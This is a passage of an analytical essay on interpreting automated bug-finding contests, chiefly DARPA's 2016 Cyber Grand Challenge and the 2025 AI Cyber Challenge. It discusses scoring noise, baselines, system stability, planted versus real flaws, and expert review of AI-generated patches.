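Two days after that reply, Dave Aitel (2017), of the security firm Immunity, wrote that his main questions were still open. He asked whether the competitors really differed, or whether the final score was "essentially noise for the thing we actually care about." He also asked how much symbolic execution added to plain fuzzing, and which bugs nobody could find and why. In his next message to the thread, Eagle (2017) answered someone else's question about the layout of the data files, saying he knew of no official description. The published data allow partial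 answers to Aitel's questions.

The competitors varied widely as attackers: Mechanical Phish exploited 15 services, Mayhem 11, Xandra four and Jima two. But the final scores barely reflected these differences. Mayhem came first overall and sixth in flags captured, and across the seven systems the rank correlation between final score and flags is only 0.14. Defence and availability account for some of this. *Xandra*, an account by the system's builders, ranks Xandra first at preventing exploits, second at keeping services running and fourth at exploiting rivals. In *CGC Wrapup Video* (August 2017), Aitel complained that the game gave so much weight to performance that it was hard to extract useful information from the scores. He thought it significant that Mayhem had won while "basically off for half the contest."

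Some of the score was also noise. Team Shellphish calculates that if the luckiest and unluckiest systems had swapped their availability measurements, the gap between them could have changed by 3.2%. That is more than the gap between any two adjacent teams from second place to sixth, but not enough to take first place from Mayhem. Measurements of one service could also affect others. After Mechanical Phish patched a single program in round 39, the measured performance of all its other patched programs collapsed, and the system responded by withdrawing every patch. It earned 1,048, 1,160 and 1,600 points in the next three rounds, when an idle machine would have earned 2,900 in each. Its shortfall over those three rounds was larger than the total by which it trailed the idle machine. Another team's system sent random guesses at the secret bytes when it had nothing better, and one guess was correct.

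Aitel raised a further objection in *DARPA CGC Recap* (2017). The systems could see each other's attacks, so a successful exploit does not show whether a system found the flaw itself or saw a rival use it. Measuring discovery would require running the systems separately.

Aitel's *To DARPA, re CGC!* (2018) reports an experiment on symbolic execution by a Shellphish member who goes by Zardus. He ran AFL, a free fuzzer that every finalist had used, on 232 programs from the contest. With six processor cores, AFL alone crashed 106 of them, nearly half, though crashes would not have been enough in the final. When he gave two of the six cores to symbolic execution, the total rose to 111, about 5% more. With four cores for AFL and twelve for symbolic execution, it reached 118, but he ran out of money before he could try AFL alone on sixteen cores, so it is unclear how much of that last gain came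 from the extra hardware.

The 62 services without a successful exploit are weak evidence of what the systems could not find. Mechanical Phish found exploitable crashes in more than 40 programs but produced only 15 exploits, partly because a stray check in its code made one of its exploit-writing tools skip every service built from several programs. Nighswander, joking about his own bias, blamed the low number of exploited services on Mayhem's breakdown. Custom heaps may have been a real obstacle, since Eagle noted that the competitors had never seen them before the final, but the scores don't show whether a service went unexploited because its flaw was hard or because a tool was broken.

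### Building the baselines

A useful baseline for any contest is the score its published rule would give an entrant that connects and does nothing. Calculating it often takes a few minutes by hand. In the 2016 final, the formula gives an idle entrant half the maximum score on any service that nobody attacks, and the match data provide the number of successful attacks. If the organisers have not released enough data to complete the calculation, the result supports much less than its headline suggests.

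Another useful baseline is the simplest entrant that does something sensible. For finding flaws, this could be an unmodified fuzzer with the same computing budget as the finalists. For repair, it could be a program that turns every crash into an exit, which would have exposed the loophole in the qualifier before any team used it. Price and colleagues recommend that organisers try out imaginary teams that do nothing, only attack, only defend, or mix the two at random. They had revised their own rules several times after such exercises.

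Reporting each result as a distance from both baselines, an idle machine and a simple competitor, is more useful than reporting only who won. Nobody entered a plain fuzzer in the 2016 final, so the nearest thing to a simple competitor is Shellphish's system with its score recalculated as if it had attacked but never patched, though its attacking half was far from simple. Mayhem scored 4.5% more than an idle machine and 2,977 points, or about 1%, more than Shellphish's recalculated 267,065.

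Entering several identical idle machines instead of one also helps. They should get the same score, so any spread between them is measurement error. A gap between two real systems that is smaller than this spread is not enough to call one better.

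## Separate skill from reliability and tactics: the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge final

Team Atlanta won the final of the AI Cyber Challenge with 392.8 points, ahead of Trail of Bits with 219.4 and Theori with 210.7. Systems earned points only for what they submitted, so an idle machine would have scored zero, and these totals avoid the main problem with the 2016 scores. They are still hard to interpret as a measure of skill, because two of the top three systems seem to have stalled partway through, and without a penalty for wrong submissions Theori would have finished second and won $1.5 million more.

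### How the final ran

The organisers spread the 63 planted flaws over 48 scored challenges built from 24 open-source repositories, 14 in C and 10 in Java. The challenges arrived in seven batches over 142.7 hours, so a system often had several open at once. Systems had 12 hours to search a whole project and six hours to examine a recent change. In Zhang and colleagues' published list of challenges, five of the 32 recent changes contained no planted flaw and tested only whether the systems would find real ones.

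DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) scheduled three unscored practice rounds between April and June so that teams could find faults in their systems. When the scored round opened, DARPA cut off access to the machines, so the teams could not restart a system that crashed.

### How a system earned points

The guide awards points for four kinds of submission:

- Proof of vulnerability: 2 points for an input that reliably crashes the program.
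- Patch: 6 points for a change that removes the flaw and passes the functional tests.
- Report check: 1 point for correctly judging whether a warning from a code-scanning tool is true.
- Bundle: up to 7 points for linking the proof, patch and warning that belong to the same flaw. A wrong link turns the bundle's value negative.

The first three lose value steadily, down to half at the deadline. A bundle of a proof and a patch is worth half of what the two earned, and linking them correctly to a warning adds 3 points. The total for each challenge is then multiplied by an accuracy factor, 1 − (1 − r)<sup>4</sup>, where r is the share of the system's counted submissions that were right.

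Suppose the program that reads a user's name is one of the 12-hour challenges. A system sends the two-hundred-letter input after three hours, with three quarters of the time left, and earns 2 × 0.875 = 1.75 points. It sends a good patch after six hours and earns 6 × 0.75 = 4.5. Bundling the two adds half of their combined 6.25 points, for a total of about 9.4. If the system also sent one useless patch, three of its four submissions, counting the bundle, would be right, and the accuracy factor would be 0.996, which barely lowers the total. With nine useless patches, the factor would fall to 0.68 and the total to 6.4.

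Under this rule, a flaw without a warning attached is worth at most 12 points, and only 2 of those are for proving it exists, so a system that finds flaws but can't fix them gets a sixth of the available points. The accuracy factor is lenient, because a system that is wrong half the time on a challenge loses only 6% of its points there.

Repeated proofs of the same flaw did not affect a team's score, but surplus patches counted as inaccurate. A patch also had to stop every known input that triggered the flaw, including inputs from rival teams and the organisers. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) pointed out before the results that a team's proofs could therefore invalidate its rivals' patches and lower their accuracy. lkmidas (2025), a participant who summarised the rules, notes that an input could count even if it only made the program time out or run out of memory. Real flaws that the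 organisers had not planted also counted if an input sent through a harness could trigger them.

### Reconciling the published results

At the award ceremony in August 2025, DARPA programme manager Andrew Carney's slides, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, reported that the teams had found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%). The organisers later recounted and arrived at 63 planted flaws. The numbers found and patched did not change, so DARPA corrected the percentages to 86% found and 68% patched. The old percentages still appear, for instance, on a page of the ACTION AI Institute, a research group connected with the Shellphish team.

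The corrected announcement contains a new mistake. It says that teams patched 68% "of the vulnerabilities identified," but the 43 flaws they patched were 68% of all 63 planted flaws and 80% of the 54 they identified.

These figures combine the results of seven systems, so a flaw counts as found if any one of them found it. No single system came close to 86%. The number of different flaws each system proved can be calculated from the submission counts and accuracy rates that Zhang and colleagues published. The table lists these numbers beside the official scores.

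| Team | Final score | Different flaws proved | Patches that scored | Points lost to inaccuracy | Spending in the final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | 31 | 0.4 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | 19 | 0.6 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | 20 | 16.3 | $31,800 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 | 14 | 13.5 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | 11 | 0.1 | $57,800 |
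| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | 3 | 0.3 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | $7,800 |

The second row matches Trail of Bits' own account (2025), which reports 28 flaws found and 19 patched. Team Atlanta's 43 includes some real flaws, so the best system proved fewer than 43 of the 63 planted ones, or less than 68%. The 86% detection rate combines the results of seven systems and should not be quoted as the rate for a single AI system.

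DARPA also compares the final with the semifinal of August 2024, when teams found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. The systems and the language models had certainly improved by the final, but the conditions had also become more favorable. In the semifinal, a patch scored only if the same system had also proved the flaw, and a crash counted only if a sanitizer had caused it. Zhang and colleagues add that semifinal systems ran in a constrained sandbox, whereas finalists managed their own machines. The challenges also differed. The rise is too large to come from the rules alone, but it can't be used to measure how much the technology improved.

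### Three counts of real flaws

The systems found real flaws as well as planted ones, and the published count of real flaws has risen. DARPA announced 18, six in C projects and 12 in Java projects. Maintainers had independently discovered and fixed one of the six C flaws. Teams had patches for 11, all in Java. Zhang and colleagues later used the full database to count 25 different zero-days in ten projects, with 12 of the flaws patched. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) then had the security firm Ada Logics test the suspected bugs before anyone reported them to maintainers. OpenSSF says the firm reproduced and confirmed 27.

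These counts come from different stages of checking, so they need not conflict. Any of them is enough to show that autonomous systems can find real flaws, and each of the seven systems found at least one.

The counts are weak evidence of how serious the flaws were. Zhang and colleagues list ten flaws in C, including four arithmetic results too large for the variable that held them, two buffer overflows and one memory leak. Most of the 15 in Java made the program run out of memory or stack space. An attacker could use such a flaw to knock a service offline, but not normally to take over the machine.

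### What does $152 buy?

DARPA reports that teams spent about $152 per "competition task" and compares this with bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The $152 figure does not match the spending per challenge or per flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $1,070 for each of 336 attempts (seven systems with 48 scored challenges each). That is about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted flaws they found, and about $8,300 for each of the 43 they patched.

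On the slide that introduced the $152 figure, Carney defined it more precisely as the cost per successful proof, patch, report check or bundle. At that rate, $359,000 would pay for about 2,360 successes, but the accuracy figures from Zhang and colleagues imply only about 430 correct submissions (roughly 200 proofs, 100 patches, 40 report checks and 90 bundles), at around $830 each.

The other 1,900 or so were probably repeats. Lacrosse alone submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single planted flaw, enough to make up half of the 2,360. DARPA has not published the calculation, so this is an inference, but it is hard to see where else so many successes could have come from.

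If repeats did count, the measure rewards a system for doing the same thing over and over. Lacrosse would come out as the most economical entrant by a wide margin, at about $6 per success. When Trail of Bits divided each team's spending by its points instead, Lacrosse was the most expensive, at $751 per point. (Theori was the cheapest at $151 per point, and the resemblance to DARPA's $152 is a coincidence.)

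Bug bounties are a poor comparison for the $6,600 figure because a company normally pays only for the first report of a flaw. A fairer figure is the amount each system spent per distinct flaw it proved. Excluding Lacrosse, this ranged from about $900 for Theori to $2,700 for All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain. The $6,600 is higher because it combines the spending of seven systems that mostly found the same flaws. Neither figure includes preparation. Each finalist received $2 million to improve its system in the year before the final, or $14 million in all, and a buyer would want to know how many future searches that cost will be spread across.

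### Why the systems stopped scoring

Zhang and colleagues had the organisers' database and the source code of all seven systems, and they discussed the final with every team. They concluded that stability (whether a system kept running) explained most of the gap between the scores.

Team Atlanta's system scored in all seven batches. The systems from Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive at first, but their scores levelled off after the third and fourth batches, respectively. The most likely cause was a Wireshark challenge in the third batch. Wireshark has 4.9 million lines of code and 47 harnesses, and the compiled files needed about a terabyte of disk space. A system that didn't clear its disks could fill them and crash. Theori's records also show that its system was still querying language models about first-batch challenges during the third batch, so it may have failed to shut down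 finished work.

The other teams also had technical problems. Lacrosse's central scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered, and afterwards the system produced only its 1,200 copies of one proof. Shellphish had set its language-model budget wrongly, which may be why it spent only $2,900 of its $50,000. The system from 42-b3yond-6ug proved 41 flaws, two fewer than the winner's. But it lost most of its patch points because of a bug in the component that submitted its work, and it finished sixth.

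The organisers planted seven flaws in POI, a Java library for Microsoft Office files, and even the winner, Team Atlanta, had its system fail silently on every POI challenge. In its account of the contest, the team ranks robustness as its top priority and recalls that a string-matching bug nearly disabled the system before the final.

The practice rounds support the same conclusion. The slides for Trail of Bits' *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk* describe the company's system, Buttercup, as the best performer in the first round, where it found and patched a flaw in both challenges. In the second round, five weeks later, it "crashed hard." Two challenges are too few to establish which system was best, but the swing shows how much one fault can affect a ranking from a single run.

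The conclusion that stability explained most of the gap rests on when the points arrived and on the teams' accounts of what broke. Zhang and colleagues did not test it by repairing the systems and running them again. Team Atlanta's system also had more ways to approach each problem than Trail of Bits' system, including eight different patching agents, and it spent 2.6 times as much. Some of that spending came simply from running for longer, but some may have bought better results.

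The logs are not enough to separate skill from reliability and tactics. Teams chose which records to send to the organisers, who had designed the collection for live monitoring and scoring. A system that submitted nothing for six hours may have searched and found nothing, or it may have stopped working, and the records often look the same in both cases. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents a direct comparison of technical ability.

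The authors were also close to the contest. Besides the members of Team Atlanta, they include members of two other finalist teams and staff of Kudu Dynamics, a company that helped to run it. All seven teams could review the passages about themselves before submission. The conclusion isn't obviously self-serving, since a winning team might have preferred credit for the cleverest methods, but it still praises the winner for robust engineering. Outsiders can check at least part of the work, because AIxCC's *Open Source Archive* contains the code of all seven systems and the scoring program.

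### How tactics decided second place

The accuracy factor cut Theori's score from 227.0 points to 210.7 and Trail of Bits' from 220.0 to 219.4, which put Trail of Bits ahead. Trail of Bits credited its second place to accuracy the day after the ceremony, before it had seen the data.

Only 20 of Theori's 63 counted patches scored. Zhang and colleagues found that its system's errors came in bursts on a few challenges, and they suspect that it generated patches in parallel without removing duplicates. The organisers had a good reason to penalise surplus patches, since a maintainer who receives three patches for one flaw has to read all three. But surplus patches are weak evidence that a system can't repair software. Theori's system proved six more flaws than Trail of Bits' Buttercup and had one more successful patch. Someone who wants as many flaws found as possible might reasonably prefer it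 to Buttercup, though someone with little time to review patches might not.

The report checks show the effect of tactics even more plainly. Of the 13 warnings, Buttercup answered one. Its designers had told it to confirm a warning only when one of its own proofs matched, so it could never reject a false one. Shellphish and 42-b3yond-6ug had language models judge all 13, and got nine and ten right. Buttercup's single point reveals nothing about how well it would have judged the other twelve. (Whether a team should gamble on an uncertain answer depends on the prize as well as the points.)

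### A plain fuzzer as the baseline

Nobody entered a plain fuzzer in 2025 either, but Zhang and colleagues tested that approach afterwards. In the laboratory, they ran several ordinary fuzzers in parallel, which shared inputs and used no language model. These found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. For repairs, they tried one of Team Atlanta's patching agents and Anthropic's general programming tool, Claude Code. Between them, the two correctly fixed 36 of the 63. The researchers concluded that simple techniques like these, run reliably, could have reached the top three.

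A rough calculation supports them. Suppose a simple system proves the 34 flaws a quarter of the way through the time allowed, earning 1.75 points for each, for a total of 59.5. Each flaw it also patches and bundles at that point adds 8.75 points. It would outscore Theori with 18 good patches and Trail of Bits with 19. That seems within reach for tools that could fix 36 flaws, although the fuzzers did not find all of those 36. The calculation also leaves out wrong patches, which were common, and the strain of handling many challenges at once, which brought down the real systems.

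The organisers made some of the flaws easy on purpose. They meant the five overflows in shadowsocks, for example, to test whether systems could patch flaws and tell similar ones apart. Many of the flaws that a fuzzer could find came in the later batches, after several systems had stopped scoring. A finalist could therefore fall behind by missing flaws that an ordinary fuzzer could have found.

The finalists also found 22 planted flaws that the fuzzers missed, and six of the seven systems found between 7 and 16 of these each. Zhang and colleagues give most of the credit to language models, and one system, All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, provides unusually clear evidence for this. It used only plain parallel fuzzing and language models, so whatever it found that the fuzzers missed probably came from the models.

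Many of these flaws were behind obstacles like the eight-byte code that defeats random guessing. Some could be reached only with a valid spreadsheet or a PDF containing a form, and others only with input that the program would first decompress or decode. A language model can read the code, work out what the input must look like and write a short script to produce it. Fifteen of the 22 flaws were in challenges about a recent code change, and the change showed roughly where to look, so the results are weaker evidence that systems can find such flaws in a whole project.

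Finalists also missed flaws that the fuzzers caught, mostly for mundane reasons. One flaw in systemd, which manages services on many Linux computers, crashed the program only on the second run. The organisers ran each proof 100 times, but systems that tested each proof only once discarded valid ones. In the video decoder dav1d, one flaw was visible only with a particular sanitizer, and Buttercup was the only system that handled it.

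A few failures look like limits of skill. Every system failed to solve either of two curl flaws that required encrypting or scrambling the input, because the language models kept getting the calculations wrong. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving the models a tool to check such steps. The models were from mid-2025, so the result may not apply to later ones.

Repairs show the same mixture. The finalists together patched 16 flaws that the two simple agents could not fix, but the simple agents fixed nine that no finalist patched. One of the nine was in Wireshark. Team Atlanta's system contained an agent that repaired this flaw in the laboratory, but in the final the system allowed only 30 minutes per flaw, and compiling Wireshark took most of that time.

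### Splitting a score into its parts

The same separation is possible for any contest that publishes its submissions task by task, with times. It takes four steps.

1. Undo the scoring rule. Count the different flaws that each system proved and the patches that held up, without speed bonuses, bundles or penalties. Where the order changes, the weights or the teams' tactics were responsible. By flaws proved, 42-b3yond-6ug moves from sixth place to second and Theori passes Trail of Bits.

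2. Find out when each system was running. Submissions, model queries and log entries are all signs of life. Compare two systems only on tasks that both were working on, and put the rest of the gap down to reliability. If the records are unclear, do the comparison twice, once with the silent tasks as failures and once without them, and report both results. Leaving them out will flatter a system that was running but found nothing.

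3. Take away what a simple tool can do on the same tasks. For the 2025 final, that means giving most weight to the flaws that parallel fuzzing missed. What remains is the best available measure of skill, though it will still include some luck.

4. Repair and rerun, if the money is there. A system that fails because of a full disk should do much better with a larger one, and if it doesn't, the disk was not the real problem. The 2025 systems are public, so anyone can try this. It would be best to keep the original language models, because newer ones are stronger and may have seen the published challenges in training.

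Which parts of a result to count depends on the claim. A hospital that wants a system to run unattended should count the outages, because it would suffer them too. Someone estimating what a hostile group could do with the same software should exclude them, since a person can restart a crashed machine in minutes. With 42-b3yond-6ug's system, the hospital would have received three good patches, while a group interested only in finding flaws would have had 41 flaws.

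## Check whether planted bugs and automatic scoring stand in for the real thing

Counts like these are based on planted flaws rather than ones programmers leave by accident, and they often depend on an automatic check rather than a maintainer to decide whether a patch is good. Planted flaws seem easier to find than the real flaws left in well-tested software, though the best-known evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Automatic checks are the bigger problem, because they accept many wrong patches.

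### Why organisers plant flaws

In *LAVA*, Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues (2016) planted flaws so that they could count the ones a tool missed as well as the ones it found. Collecting real flaws is slow, and *LAVA* cites an earlier project that took about six months to document 14. Published flaws also become less useful as tests when developers tune their tools on them. A language model's training data may also include a published flaw and its repair. Zhang and colleagues report that the organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge made most of their flaws by hand for this reason. Planting also lets an organiser give every team the same set of flaws.

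Planting bugs also prevents miscounting, because the organiser can give each one a recognisable sign. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) found problems in the experiments of all 32 fuzzing papers they examined, and one of the most common was counting crashes instead of bugs. They fuzzed cxxfilt, a small programming utility, and collected about 57,000 crashing inputs that the fuzzer classed as unique. They then applied the program's later repairs one by one to see which crashes each repair stopped, and nine repairs accounted for nearly all of them. A more careful method, which compares the functions that were running when the program crashed, still gave 595 supposed bugs instead of nine.

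### Are planted flaws easier to find?

LAVA is a tool that plants flaws automatically. It runs a program on a sample file and looks for bytes that the program reads but hardly uses. Then it adds code that overruns memory when four of those bytes have one particular value. In the program that reads a user's name, for example, it could add an overflow that happens only if an unused part of the message contains the letters "lava". LAVA can add such a flaw and produce an input that triggers it in about 15 seconds.

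Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues put 2,265 of these flaws into four small Unix utilities and called the set LAVA-M. A fuzzer and a symbolic-execution tool, given five hours per utility, together found 41 of the flaws, less than 2%. But *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) reports that later fuzzers found every flaw in the set, and that existing tools could find most of them within seconds or minutes.

The artificial trigger helps to explain this. The four-byte value has to appear somewhere in the program, so a fuzzer can list all the program's constants and try them. Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, measured how much this helps on a newer set of planted flaws. The fuzzer AFL found 15 of 861 without the list of constants and 655 with it. Real flaws usually depend on calculations over several parts of the input, so a list of constants helps much less in finding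 them.

Bundt and colleagues also compared planted flaws with real ones. They ran eight fuzzers for 733,000 hours of processor time on 20 targets, most of them from Rode0day, a recurring bug-finding contest that uses planted flaws. These targets contained at least 50 already reported real flaws. The fuzzers triggered thousands of planted flaws but none of these real ones.

This result exaggerates the difference. Of the 50 real flaws, 28 were in tcpdump, a network tool. Seventeen of those 28 had a known triggering input, and all 17 needed command-line options that the experiment never used, so no fuzzer could have found them. Most of the real flaws were also visible only with a sanitizer, which the experiment didn't use.

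A fairer comparison comes from `file`, a program that identifies file types. Two of its real flaws could be detected without a sanitizer. Together, the fuzzers found all 72 flaws planted in one version of the program but neither of these real ones. Every planted flaw was at most one step away from code that the fuzzers typically reached within an hour, while the two real flaws were at least two functions away. Across three programs, 172 of 204 planted flaws were that close to easily reached code. LAVA puts them there because it can only plant flaws along a path that the program has already followed when processing a sample file.

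The comparison includes only two real flaws, and both had survived years of testing. Google's OSS-Fuzz service had been testing `file` for that long, so most of the easy flaws were probably gone. The comparison therefore applies to old, heavily tested code. A planted flaw may be a reasonable substitute for one that a programmer introduced yesterday, because neither has been through years of fuzzing.

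Planted bugs also differ from real ones in their mix of types. The original LAVA planted only buffer overflows, and its designers doubted that their method would work for errors in a program's logic or cryptography. *FIXREVERTER* describes a more realistic method, which looks for code that resembles programmers' fixes for published vulnerabilities and undoes those fixes. In the name-reading program, it might remove the check that rejects long names. The method put nearly 8,000 flaws into ten programs, but each is only a likely bug, whereas LAVA supplies an input that triggers each of its flaws.

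Some benchmarks use real flaws instead of invented ones. Magma puts past flaws back into real programs, though Bundt and colleagues consider such hand-built collections still fairly small. CyberGym is much larger, and GLM-5.3's corrected score of 78.8% on it is high for real flaws. But the model was given descriptions of the flaws, so it didn't have to discover them. CyberGym also takes its flaws from OSS-Fuzz, so a fuzzer had already found them.

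Bundt and colleagues couldn't tell whether the same tools do best on planted and real flaws, because none of the eight fuzzers found any of the real ones. The ranking might differ. QSYM, which combines fuzzing with symbolic execution, found the most planted flaws in `file`, but in a later experiment, improved versions of two other fuzzers, AFL++ and Honggfuzz, occasionally found three of the program's four known real flaws. This is weak evidence, because the tools had changed between the two experiments.

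Even on real programs, the ranking of tools depends on which programs the tester chooses. Klees and colleagues found that a newer fuzzer, AFLFast, generally beat AFL on three utilities from one software package, but found no statistically significant difference on two programs that process images and video. Until someone runs the same tools on comparable sets of planted and real flaws, it is safest to treat a contest ranking as evidence about planted flaws only.

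### How realistic were DARPA's targets?

Klees and colleagues report that a set of the 2016 programs, written for the simplified DECREE system, averaged 1,774 lines of code each and that many communicated through simple text commands. Wireshark, a target in 2025, has 4.9 million lines. *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!*, however, considers the 2016 programs' flaws diverse and similar to those in real software. Both assessments could be right, since a realistic flaw is still easier to find in 1,774 lines than in millions. Klees and colleagues knew of no independent study of how realistic either these programs or LAVA-M were.

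The AI Cyber Challenge addressed several of these complaints. It used real projects, and its 63 planted flaws covered 34 types of weakness, from memory errors to flaws that let an outsider run commands. But it gave the systems three kinds of help that someone searching ordinary software might not have.

The 24 projects in the final came with 301 fuzzing harnesses, and the organisers excluded five further challenges from scoring because they had none. From a harness, a system can learn which code an outsider can reach and what form the input takes, and writing a good one requires knowledge of the project. The final therefore doesn't show how well the systems would do on software that nobody has prepared for fuzzing.

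The organisers also narrowed the search by putting 30 of the 63 flaws in challenges about a recent change to the code, and those changes were only 163 to 1,407 lines long. The flaw didn't have to be in the changed lines. *PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) explains that a change might switch on a feature that exposes an older flaw. Developers need tools that check new code before they accept it, so these challenges are realistic for that job, but not for searching a whole project.

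The size of a change was also a clue to whether it contained a planted flaw. Changes with a planted flaw were no longer than 1,500 lines, while those without one ran from about 3,200 lines to more than a million. A team that guessed this could have skipped the longer changes without missing a planted flaw, though it would have missed any real flaws in them.

Unlike real flaws, at least three of the planted ones were backdoors labelled with the word "flag", as in a capture-the-flag contest. They were in curl, systemd and the Java library Commons Compress, and a system could repair each one by deleting the labelled code. Still, ordinary fuzzers missed the ones in curl and Commons Compress, because one required input in a particular format and the other could be reached only when a mathematical condition was met. The labels probably made these flaws much easier to repair than to trigger.

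Contestants in 2025 could not be sure there was anything to find, because seven of the 16 whole-project challenges contained no planted flaw. The other nine averaged almost four. This is a better test than a contest in which every target is known to be faulty, but it doesn't show how long a system should keep searching a mature project before giving up, a decision that costs a real user money.

The final also allows a comparison that laboratory studies rarely can, because the same systems worked on planted and real flaws in the same week. The teams together patched 43 of the 54 planted flaws they found (80%) but only 12 of the 25 real ones (48%). The gap is fairly large for such small numbers, but it doesn't prove that real flaws are harder to repair, because the two groups differed in type. Most of the real Java flaws made a program run out of memory or stack space, whereas several of the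 planted ones had well-known repairs, such as a safer setting for reading XML files. Some systems may also have broken down just after finding a real flaw, before they could patch it. Even so, an estimate of how often these systems would repair real flaws should start closer to 48% than to 80%.

### Patches that pass every check and are still wrong

Kim, Min and colleagues call a patch "plausible" if the patched program compiles, no longer crashes on the input that exposed the bug, and passes its functional tests. A correct patch also removes the underlying defect and leaves the program's other behaviour unchanged. A computer can check plausibility in minutes, but nobody has a reliable automatic test of whether a patch to a large program is correct.

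Automatic scoring can change which patching agent ranks higher. In a laboratory test of two simple agents, Zhang and colleagues supplied a crashing input and crash report for each of 63 planted flaws. Claude Code produced patches that passed every automatic check for 53 flaws, but experts found that 20 of those patches were wrong. The other agent, MultiRetrieval, passed on 57, of which 26 were wrong. MultiRetrieval therefore led by four on the automatic score but had two fewer correct patches after expert review.

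Newer models do better. *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), by Team Atlanta members at Georgia Tech, tested ten combinations of agent software and model on the same 63 flaws in February 2026 and reviewed all 630 resulting patches by hand. The models were versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, OpenAI's GPT-5 Codex and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The best combinations fixed about 45 of the flaws correctly, and about a fifth of their patches that passed the automatic checks were wrong. The weakest combination fixed about 36 correctly, and about two fifths of its patches that passed were wrong.

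The post gives these results as rounded counts of correct patches and correctness rates. Dividing a count by its rate gives a rough estimate of how many patches passed the automatic checks.

| Agent | Passed automatic checks (of 63) | Correct on expert reading | Wrong among those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRetrieval, 2025 model | 57 | 31 | 46% |
| Claude Code, 2025 model | 53 | 33 | 38% |
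| Weakest combination, February 2026 | about 60 | about 36 | about 40% |
| Best combinations, February 2026 | about 56 | about 45 | about 20% |

The best and weakest combinations of 2026 have about the same automatic score, and neither scores much higher than the agents with a 2025 model. Experts who read the patches found a clear improvement, from 33 correct patches to about 45. The automatic score could hardly reflect this improvement because it was already so close to its maximum.

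Team Atlanta ran each combination only once, so differences of a few patches between combinations could be luck. Models released since February may well make fewer mistakes. Experts can also disagree about whether a patch is correct, although the reviewers classed only four of the wrong patches as controversial.

The contest's count of 43 patched flaws doesn't have this problem, because the organisers read the submitted patches. They also found that, of the patches that counted towards accuracy, 16% of Team Atlanta's and 21% of Trail of Bits' were wrong. All 11 of Shellphish's were right. Its system fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting the patch, which probably filtered out bad ones, but 11 out of 63 is also a small number.

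#### A patch that stops the crash and leaves the defect

Suppose a program's printing and saving features share a routine for closing a record. The routine gives the record's memory back to the system. It should also erase the program's note of where that memory was (a pointer), but the programmer forgot that step.

A fuzzer finds an input that closes a record and then prints it. The program crashes because it uses an old pointer to memory it has already freed. The crash report lists the printing code, so an agent adds a line there that erases the pointer before printing. The input no longer causes a crash, and the functional tests pass because none of them tries to save a closed record. Saving one can still crash the program. The correct patch is a line in the shared routine, but the agent could pass without changing that routine.

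Agents made this kind of mistake when patching planted flaws in systemd and in libexif, a library for reading photo data. Team Atlanta found that 38 of its 145 wrong patches treated the symptom and not the cause. Another 28 had a check that was too weak or incomplete. The largest group, 55 patches, fixed the flaw but changed how the program normally behaves. In the earlier study, for example, one patch for the image library libavif stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures.

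Some mistakes came from trusting data that an attacker controls. Network packets include a length value, which an attacker can set to any number. In one Wireshark challenge, many agents added a length check that relied on this value. A test that uses only the original crashing input may not expose the mistake.

Team Atlanta also had a model choose the best of several patches that had passed. Its choices were usually at least as good as the best single agent's work, and three candidates gave most of the benefit. This reduces the number of wrong patches but doesn't show how many remain, so it doesn't replace expert reading.

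### What other papers count as fixed

Papers that reuse the contest's flaws don't all define a correct patch the same way. In *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching*, Xu, Sheng and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Code repaired 16 of 19 Java flaws, while the best system built specifically for patching repaired 13. They counted a patch as correct if it stopped the crash and passed the functional tests. If experts rejected 38% of the 16, as they did with Claude Code's patches in the larger study, about ten would remain. The systems also received the code change that had introduced each flaw, which gave them a strong hint about where to fix it.

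*Prism* (2026) introduces another patching system and reports that the system fixed 77 of 92 "real-world vulnerabilities" from the AI Cyber Challenge. The projects were real, but the organisers planted most of the flaws in the contest's final. Prism fixed 13 of the 21 vulnerabilities whose crash reports did not show where the repair was needed (62%), and 64 of the other 71 (90%). A patching system will therefore look better in a contest whose crash reports mostly show where the repair is needed than in one whose reports often don't.

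### Three checks on a result

The first step is to sort the planted flaws by type and compare the proportions with those among published vulnerabilities in similar software. If they differ, the score can be reweighted. For example, a system that finds 80% of memory errors and 20% of logic errors will score 65% in a contest where three quarters of the flaws are memory errors and the rest are logic errors. The same system would find 35% of the flaws in software where only a quarter are memory errors. Flaws that came with a hint, such as a recent change or a label, are also worth scoring separately.

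The next step is to rescore the systems on real flaws. The real flaws that systems find by accident in a contest are a start, but they don't give a detection rate because nobody knows how many others the systems missed. An evaluator can measure that rate by running the systems on an old version of a project and checking what share of the flaws reported since then they find. The reports should be newer than the language model's training data. Before the run, the evaluator should confirm that every known triggering input works in the test set-up, with the right sanitizers and command-line options. Otherwise the systems may miss flaws because the set-up can't trigger them, as the fuzzers did with those 17 flaws in tcpdump.

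For repairs, two experts should independently read a random sample of the patches that passed. The sample has to be reasonably large, because if they reject six of 30 patches, the estimated error rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 39%. Zhang and colleagues spent one person-week checking the patches from each of their two agents, while the language models cost $120 for one agent and $222 for the other. Expert reading may therefore cost far more than producing the patches, so anyone who publishes a repair rate should say whether experts checked the repairs.

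## Test for overfitting and lucky winners

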